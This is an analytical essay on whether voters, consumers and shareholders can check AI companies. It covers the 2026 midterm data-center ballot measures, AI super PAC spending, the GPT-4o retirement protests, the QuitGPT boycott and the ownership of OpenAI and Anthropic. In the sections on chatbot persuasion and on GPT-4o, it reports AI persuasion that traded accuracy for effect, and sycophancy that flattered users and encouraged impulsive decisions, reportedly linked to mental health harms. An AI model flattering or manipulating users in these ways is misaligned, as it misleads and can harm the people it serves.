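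The White House has shown little interest in slowing AI down, and Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" it (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). On September 29, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so it can't exempt the companies from antitrust law. Private encouragement from officials wouldn't protect them either, because the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal government approval does not make an illegal agreement legal. Congress could pass an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

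## Elections: data centers and AI money in the 2026 US midterms

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new Congress, which can make rules for every AI company. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them.

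To skeptics, this is about as fast as a democracy can respond, since ChatGPT was less than four years old. Proponents can ask whether people voted to keep their influence or to keep their electricity bills down, and whether money from AI companies will stop Congress from acting.

### How data centers became a political issue

A data center that constantly draws 100 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes. The local utility may have to build power plants and lines to supply it. Suppose the construction costs $600 million, which the utility recovers over 20 years at $30 million a year, ignoring interest. If regulators charge the data center the full amount, nobody else pays. If they charge it half, and the utility has 500,000 other customers, each pays $30 more a year. If the data center closes after five years, those customers may also have to pay what remains of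 its share.

In most states, politicians appoint the regulators who make these decisions, but Georgians elect theirs. In November 2025, after a campaign about rising bills and data centers, two Democrats unseated Republican members of Georgia's utility commission with more than 60% of the vote. Georgia's Democrats had not won a statewide race for state office since 2006.

Residents also fought individual projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, though most were only delayed. A blocked project can reappear nearby. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex land for a large data center, and the developer went ahead with plans to build it outside the city limits.

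Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement against data centers to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI. By August 2026, opposition had spread to both parties. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes its writers' survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% of respondents and 52% of Republicans opposed building data centers in their communities.

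Americans had worried about AI and jobs for longer. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But a company doesn't need a permit to replace its clerks with software, so local voters had no decision to overturn. A data center needs land, water, electricity and usually a local council's approval, so people who disliked AI for any reason could try to stop one.

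### What the ballot measures changed

Mother Jones reports that citizens, rather than elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures. It also cites an estimate by a campaign group, Data Center Resistance, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high estimate, but even if the ratio is several times too high, the companies' spending achieved very little.

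| Place | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urbana, Ohio | Ban data centers | Passed with 76% |
| Hubbard, Ohio | Ban data centers | Passed with 77% |
| Joliet, Illinois | Restrict data centers | Passed with nearly 80% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require public hearings before approving large industrial projects | Failed |
| Clarksville, Arkansas (December 1) | Allow up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center | Passed |

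About half of the measures were in Ohio, where Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 257 data centers. Most measures restricted data centers without banning them outright. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the most common type capped electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary data centers but not the huge ones that AI companies want. Others required voters' consent for large projects or imposed a pause, in some cases for only 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes one of the strictest, a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can lift.

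State law often protects projects that already have approval. According to National Law Review, the owners of these projects are likely to benefit from the new limits, because they will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. The measures could therefore enrich some of the companies that voters were angry with.

In Clarksville, construction had already begun on a $6.6 billion data center project when voters approved the bonds for it, according to Platt (2026) in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The city council had approved the bonds in July, and residents collected enough signatures to force a referendum. The vote was about financing, not about whether to build the data center, as McCauley (2026) points out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

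Towns also compete with one another. For example, a data center might offer two neighboring towns $10 million a year in taxes to whichever one hosts it, while its noise, traffic and water use would cost the residents of each town $6 million a year. A town that accepts the data center gains $4 million a year, while a town that refuses loses $6 million if its neighbor accepts. So each town has a reason to accept, even though the two together lose $2 million a year.

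A state could prevent this by making one rule for all its towns. A proposal for a statewide limit in Ohio did not qualify for the 2026 ballot. But Rosado writes in the column *How Data Centers Can Survive Future Elections* (2026) that the incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio pledged to halt construction. If they do, it would matter a great deal, because Texas and Ohio are centers of the industry. Companies could still build abroad. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) mentions that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

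Control over land and electricity is still a better source of future leverage than most. An AI company that needed no workers would not be hurt by a strike, but it would need more electricity than ever, so a refusal to connect it to the grid would still hurt it. The proponents' argument tends to leave out that people who lose their value as workers can still control, through their governments, things that AI companies can't operate without.

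But they may choose to sell that control. Rosado reports that Google is paying Cedar Rapids, Iowa, $400,000 a year for 15 years to compensate for noise and land use, or about $3 a year for each resident. He also mentions counties in Wisconsin, Iowa and North Carolina that have set up advisory panels on data centers. These panels give residents some say over a project, but the company and the county can ignore their advice.

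### What people were voting against

Poll results from around the election seem to conflict on how much AI mattered. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. The Cato Institute cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of respondents considered AI and data centers the most important issue, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth of 11 issues.

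The results differ mostly because the polls asked different questions. Voters who rate each issue separately can call all of them major. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 people, about 9 in 10 said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, while only about a quarter said AI was crucial, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). For *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) asked 3,000 voters to pick their top five issues; 60% picked the cost of living, 39% picked jobs and the economy, and AI was not among the leading answers.

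Democrats would therefore probably have won without the backlash against AI. CBS News (2026) described the election as clearly a referendum on Trump, with the economy as the main complaint. In the survey described in Talking Points Memo, people who opposed data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This could be because opposition to data centers affected their votes, but people who had already chosen the Democrats for other reasons may also have adopted their candidates' view of data centers.

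The same researchers asked people to explain their opposition to data centers in their own words.

| Reason for opposing data centers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Lower quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the third reason comes close to what proponents worry about. Even there, the respondent the researchers quote wanted AI to be better regulated and proven safe, which is not the same as wanting people to keep their place in the economy and the state. A company could meet most of the other objections by paying for its own power plant, recycling its water and building farther from houses, and AI would still replace people just as quickly.

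However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centers, while people who expect it to help are more open to them. About 6 in 10 voters in the AP poll expected AI to hurt society. People may mention water and noise because those are the arguments that work at a zoning hearing. Pew also found in 2025 that 55% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, but no ballot measure addressed this.

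At least one winner, William Lawrence, who took a House seat in Michigan, centered his campaign on opposing local data centers but also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### How earlier automation changed votes

Research on industrial robots gives some evidence of how people vote when they lose work to machines but have no building, such as a data center, to vote against. *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

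They used characteristics such as education to estimate which job each person would probably have had before robots spread. Using current jobs would have made a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a taxi appear safe from robots. To measure each person's exposure, they combined this estimate with how easily machines can do that job and how quickly the person's country was installing robots. People with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even when the researchers accounted for attitudes toward immigration, cultural traditionalism and globalization.

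So voters do react to automation, but the parties they turned to campaigned mainly against immigrants, and reducing immigration would not bring back jobs lost to robots. Goldstein and Salib rely on voters to remove failing governments, which works only if some later government finds the cause. Otherwise, voters can keep dismissing governments for decades while the parties compete over the wrong remedy.

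Telling people about automation's effects may not change which policies they support. For *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation affects jobs. The workers became more convinced that it threatened jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change.

In 2026, voters at least targeted the right industry. If AI reduces employment mainly because companies hire fewer people, as American payroll data suggest, its effects on jobs will be harder to see than a data center.

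### AI money on both sides

AI executives and investors paid for large campaigns for and against regulation, mainly through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, with money from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, supports stricter ones. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

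| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The success rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning anyway and the other eight had a 40% chance. Then about 41 would win even if the money had no effect.

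Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in June. According to federal records analyzed in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race. His defeat is the proponents' best example of AI money removing a politician who wanted to regulate AI. However, his supporters in the industry outspent his opponents by almost two to one, so money alone can't explain why he lost.

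The attack on Bores also cost Leading the Future a $25 million donation. Brockman had planned it as his second but dropped it after many OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports. Those employees had influence because OpenAI needs them to build its models. But OpenAI is trying to automate AI research, and automated researchers would be less likely to object to such donations.

After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. They often lost when they did spend there. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite about $4 million from groups that want light regulation.

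In White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning. Most of the money came from crypto, so this is much better evidence that crypto money failed than that AI money did. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, where Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers".

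Research on campaigns helps explain why AI groups concentrated on primaries. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reviewed 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't use party to choose between them and money can matter more.

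Individual donors spent far more than the AI super PACs. Musk put more than $445 million into the election. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), about $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, one of the Democratic winners, campaigned against data centers.

These results count against the claim that rich AI companies can buy elections. They are weaker evidence about what happens between elections. A politician may avoid a fight with the industry for fear of being targeted as Bores was, and nobody can count the bills that are never introduced for this reason. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, expects members of Congress to be much more frightened of voters than of pro-AI spending, though that may be true only until voters turn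 their attention to something else.

Much of the money for stricter rules came from people who became rich building AI, including the head of a leading AI company, so Public First's success also doesn't show that ordinary people can match the industry's money. Voters who want rules that both factions of the industry dislike, such as a limit on how many jobs AI may replace, would have no such donors.

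### A voluntary accord and a divided government

The Trump administration spent the year before the election trying to limit regulation of AI. The Senate blocked one attempt in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with laws it considered "onerous".

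Colorado weakened its AI law before any court had ruled on the challenges to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement law in May 2026 that relies on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Manny Rutinel, who helped design the original law, won a seat in Congress six months later.

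The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, came five weeks before the election. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also promised board committees on AI, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Outside auditors could catch serious mistakes, and a voluntary agreement took much less time than a statute would have. But the accord only covers how the companies control their AI systems. Even if they keep their promises, it doesn't address how many people those systems replace or give voters any new influence.

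Congress could replace the accord with a law, but the president could veto it. Democrats have the largest congressional majority in half a century, but they still need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

NDTV Profit quotes Leading the Future's spokesman making the same point, that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Companies that want fewer rules mostly have to stop bills, which is easier than passing them.

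Progress has been fastest on the energy costs of data centers, voters' most concrete complaint. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, have federal regulators protect households from those costs, according to Crowell & Moring. Senators still have to amend it and hold a final vote.

Rules on AI itself have moved more slowly. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the most powerful AI models, would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. On November 19, one of its sponsors published a plan to let stricter state laws stand, but nobody has yet released the new text. The election may have encouraged this change. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

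### Whose preferences become law

Political scientists disagree about how often the American government does what most voters want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a proposed policy change. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded which major interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

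Policy seemed to follow the wishes of average citizens when their preferences were analyzed alone. Their influence almost disappeared once the analysis included the affluent and interest groups. A change that about one in five affluent people favored had an 18% chance of adoption, compared with 45% for a change that four in five favored.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, looked at the same questions and found that the middle class and the affluent agreed on nearly 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a difference of about ten decisions in two decades. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the original method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens, because the two groups' wishes are so similar that their effects are hard to separate.

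The critics make it hard to claim that average Americans have no influence. But if people with middle incomes usually get the policies they want when the affluent agree, it matters whether that agreement will last. The affluent here are people at the 90th percentile of income, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, so they are probably successful lawyers or managers rather than billionaires. They live mostly on their salaries, and if AI replaced them too, they would have the same reason as everyone else to want protection. The proponents' fear fits a much smaller group, the owners of AI companies, whom Gilens and Page could not study separately.

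Their most relevant finding for AI may be that even when four-fifths of the public wanted a policy change, it happened only about 43% of the time, because American institutions make change hard. Companies can replace people with AI under existing law, so this gridlock helps them. It would be a protection, as skeptics usually think it is, if the law had to change first.

### Chatbots as campaigners

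Voters can correct mistakes only if their opinions are at least partly their own, and AI is getting better at changing opinions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps to explain how. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The models that made the most factual claims in a conversation were the most persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to half, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month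 later.

Chatbots can also affect how people feel about candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. This is roughly four times the measured effect of political advertisements in earlier elections.

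Participants in these experiments were paid, but a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and most people avoid canvassers. The Cato Institute concludes that AI disinformation did not disrupt the 2026 midterms. This is plausible for fake videos, which journalists look for. Millions of private conversations that each moved someone slightly would be much harder to notice, but the results give little sign that such conversations helped the AI industry, since voters turned against it.

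If both parties used equally good chatbots, their efforts might mostly cancel out, as television advertisements do. A candidate who wanted to restrict AI companies might have to rent a chatbot from one of them, and the company could refuse or secretly make it less persuasive. But the 2025 British study found that special training could make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, so candidates who oppose the AI companies may not need those companies' chatbots.

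## Consumer choice: the ChatGPT users who got GPT-4o back

Paying customers can act faster than voters because they can leave a company without waiting for an election. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and a day later users got the company to promise to bring it back. They needed no law, contract or court, and skeptics of gradual disempowerment read such episodes as proof that buyers discipline AI companies. But OpenAI withdrew the model again six months later, and protests failed to bring it back.

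### One victory and several defeats

GPT-4o had a warm, encouraging style that many people liked. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, by Yiwen Wu's calculation in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the demonstration. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that ChatGPT users lost the older models as soon as they got GPT-5.

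TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that users filled an online question session with complaints, and that some announced they had cancelled their subscriptions. On August 8, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it. By August 12, all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Free users did not get it back.

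On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models now offered a friendlier style, which users could adjust, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The second figure partly reflects OpenAI's decisions. Users quoted in ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* objected that the company had put GPT-4o behind a paywall and made another model the default. News reports in 2025 said roughly 5% of users paid, so 0.1% of all users would be about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. From September 2025, ChatGPT also switched some emotional conversations to a different model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Altman had said that usage would decide the model's future, but OpenAI controlled much of what determined usage. Even so, 2% is a small share, and most paying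 users seem to have moved on without much trouble.

The campaign to save GPT-4o continued under the name Keep4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), covers the campaign's demands up to October 2026. Some demands concern the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let other people run it.

| Date | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
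| August 2025 | Bring GPT-4o back | OpenAI restored it for paying users |
| September 2025 | Stop switching users to other models | OpenAI called the switching a safety measure and continued it |
| January 2026 | Keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI retired it on February 13 |
| February 2026 | Release the weights for research | No response |
| July 2026 | Release the weights, or at least promise not to delete them | No response |

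A petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October, and the February petition for its weights had 472. About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it releases, so the most modest of these demands was possible to meet.

The protesters got something besides six more months of GPT-4o. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which would have benefited many people who never protested. However, OpenAI could also withdraw these improvements, and it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

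### Why the most attached users had the least leverage

When an organization gets worse, people can leave or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice. A complaint has more force when the person making it might leave.

An example with invented numbers shows how a company could reasonably give in to users once and refuse later. Suppose an old model costs $1 million a month to run and each subscriber pays $20 a month. If 200,000 subscribers would cancel without the model, the company would lose $4 million a month, so it restores it. Six months later, newer models satisfy most of those people and only 30,000 would still cancel. They pay $600,000 a month in total, which is less than the model costs to run, so the company retires it. Those 30,000 may miss the model far more than the others did, but that doesn't increase the revenue the company would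 lose.

The GPT-4o users who were attached to the model also could hardly threaten to buy it from a competitor, because no competitor sold it. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work. Relatively few people wrote about moving to another service. Some had named their chatbot and thought of it as inseparable from the model; one user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent ChatGPT's users in general.

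*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who built their own substitutes. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software use its models. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API on January 14, 2027, according to *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026). Developers will have kept access for 11 months longer than ordinary subscribers, who had 15 days' notice in 2026.

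### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a politically motivated campaign, relied instead on users leaving ChatGPT. It began in early 2026, partly over a donation by OpenAI's Greg Brockman to a group supporting Donald Trump, and grew much larger at the end of February. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of Defense use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and the government labeled the company a "supply chain risk". FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, but many people doubted that OpenAI's safeguards would work.

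The campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) reports that this included people who had only shared messages about the boycott. Data from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), is a better measure. On February 28, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. New downloads fell by 13% that day, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51%.

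These figures give only rates of change, so they don't show how many people left. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and someone who deleted it could reinstall it a week later. ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*. Even if all 1.5 million people had been daily users who left for good, they would have been 0.6% of that total. The evidence covers only a few days and does not establish a lasting loss of users.

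The effect on company policy is clearer. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI kept the contract, and the boycott can't be the only reason for the amendment, because people who weren't customers also criticized the company. Still, the amendment addressed one of the boycotters' main objections within days.

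QuitGPT's supporters could leave easily because Claude does much the same things as ChatGPT. This made their threat credible, but it also meant that many moved to another AI company. Such a boycott can reward the company with the better policy on surveillance, but it does little about a practice that all AI companies share, such as selling software that replaces workers. Neither group of protesters tried to stop companies from selling such software.

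### Who decides what buyers want

Both protests rest on the assumption that people know what they want and can use their money to get it. Davidson makes the same assumption in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* when he argues that people would keep control of culture. He accepts that AI systems may produce most of what people read, watch and listen to, but says people will decide which of these products succeed if they still have much more money than AI systems do.

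Davidson also expects people to correct bad choices by watching one another. Someone who spends all day on a manipulative app will visibly do badly and lose money and status. Other people, including the next generation, will copy those who do well by choosing things that help them flourish. Davidson says this is a reason to doubt that culture must go wrong, though it doesn't guarantee that culture will stay healthy.

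Kulveit replied that this takes people's preferences as given, as economists usually do. But people learn much of what they want from the culture around them, so whoever produces nearly all of that culture partly decides what people will later choose to buy. Being rich does not protect people from this influence. Kulveit's example is the anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan that influence right-wing discussion in the United States. The people who run them earn very little, yet he thinks they have influenced the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

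Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, so people will still control what shapes their preferences. He also doubted the example. He thinks the ideas that were bad for Musk have generally reduced Musk's influence, which is how the correction should work.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that human owners already produce clickbait. Like the hammer maker, a company that stops producing it for its readers' sake will lose business to its competitors. Owners can change what a machine produces, but owning it doesn't give them a reason to, and the people whose preferences a media company shapes don't own the company.

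A different commenter gave a better argument for the skeptics. The French court read Voltaire although he mocked it, because nobody on the king's side was as witty. When good writers are scarce, readers put up with opinions they dislike. AI could give every side witty writing. Even if only 1% of AI-written culture argued for keeping people in charge, it might be as entertaining as the other 99%, so people could choose the message they preferred. This would protect people who already wanted to stay in charge, but it would help less if the rest of the culture had gradually changed what they wanted.

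### Did OpenAI serve a preference or create one?

GPT-4o is a partial test of this dispute, because OpenAI has explained how users' reactions shaped the model. After training a model on a large amount of text, OpenAI has it write answers to many prompts, then uses reward signals to score the answers for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

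In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version praised users' ideas, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update to everyone because a small group of ordinary users had tried it and seemed to like it. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

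Here, following consumers' choices caused the problem. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and sell homemade candles may give a thumbs-up to enthusiastic praise, then regret quitting six months later. The model is trained on the thumbs-up but usually not on the regret. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

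The people who protested in August were not asking for this version, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. GPT-4o also served some preferences that they had before ChatGPT existed. Altman said that some users had never had anyone support them, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Others wanted help with creative work.

There is also evidence that GPT-4o led people to want new things from a chatbot. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examines posts in a large online forum for ChatGPT users. Among posts about ChatGPT's positive effects, the share concerning mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o's release to 41% afterwards, while the share about productivity stayed at 23%. GPT-4o may not have caused the whole increase, because other things changed over the same period, including who used ChatGPT and what they had heard about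 it. But the increase is what one would expect if people discovered by using GPT-4o that they wanted emotional support from software.

People may also have become attached to GPT-4o itself, not just to qualities they could get elsewhere. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy and rejected it. The paper treats the protest as grief over a lost companion rather than a rational judgment that the replacement was worse. This seems too dismissive of people who had spent months adapting their work to one model. But both they and the users who missed a companion wanted GPT-4o partly because they had already used it so much, and that part of their preference did not exist before OpenAI sold them the product.

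VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports one researcher's view that the campaign was itself a warning, because the model had pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. This reasoning would make almost any popular product look dangerous, since people also protest when a television channel cancels their favorite show, although a chatbot, unlike a show, adapts to each user and can answer them at any hour.

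The episode supports Kulveit's claim that producers partly create what buyers want, and can do so without meaning to. It also supports Davidson's answer, because OpenAI owned the model and could withdraw it. But the company's managers held that control, and the users who cared most had no say in the decision.

Davidson's hope that people will copy those who flourish has less support here, because it depends on seeing how other people live. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so neighbors can't notice them the way they might notice heavy drinking. Some of the alleged harm became public through the courts instead. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports that by February 2026 OpenAI faced eight lawsuits claiming that GPT-4o's affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. It presents the lawsuits as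 the reason OpenAI retired the model, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them. If the lawsuits did play a part, liability law put pressure on the company to change while its most loyal customers were asking it not to.

### How much of the money comes from consumers

A consumer boycott can hurt an AI company only as much as the company depends on consumers. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 70% of OpenAI's recurring revenue came from consumers. By March 2026, OpenAI said businesses provided more than 40% of its revenue, and it expected their share to match that of consumers by the end of the year. Anthropic already earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses in 2025. If a quarter of its consumers left, a company that gets 70% of its revenue from consumers would lose 17.5% of its revenue, while one that gets 20% from them would lose only 5%.

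Businesses also buy AI, and they can be more demanding than consumers, but they want different things. An insurer that uses AI to process claims cares about cost and accuracy, and it may be buying the software to employ fewer people. Its own customers could object, but most of them would have to know how it makes decisions, care about it and be willing to pay more.

Consumers would still have indirect influence as long as businesses ultimately sell to them, but that influence would shrink if their wages fell. Suppose an economy has 90 workers, who live on wages, and ten owners, and everyone spends all they earn. If AI doubled total income while wages fell by half, the workers' share of spending would fall to a quarter of what it was.

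| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by all 90 workers | 60 | 30 |
| Spending by all 10 owners | 40 | 170 |
| Workers' share of spending | 60% | 15% |
| Workers whose spending equals one owner's | 6 | 51 |

The workers may not be much poorer in practice if AI makes most goods cheaper. They can still choose between brands and cancel subscriptions, and companies will still compete for their 30. But producers will put most of their effort into what the owners want, and the owners' tastes will decide which films and chatbots get the most investment. Unlike a vote in an election, a buyer's influence shrinks as their income falls, so workers could keep theirs only if they received public payments or owned a share of the companies.

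## Share ownership: who receives and who directs the income from AI

If AI takes over most paid work, the income that workers used to earn will go to whoever owns the AI systems, the computers that run them and the companies that use them. People own these companies, so people would still receive the money, and more of them could buy shares. A share usually gives its owner part of a company's profits and a vote on who runs it. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely separated profits from votes, so someone can profit from their AI without any influence over what it does.

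### Who owns OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019, it added a company that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap on October 28, 2025, when it restructured and gave investors ordinary shares. Afterwards, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. Each of these stakes shrinks when OpenAI sells new shares to someone else.

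The old limit would have mattered most if AI became as valuable as the proponents expect. Suppose an early investor put in $1 billion and the stake grew to $300 billion. The nonprofit would have received $200 billion of that under the old rules, but now the investor keeps it all. The Foundation can claim extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would offset some of the loss.

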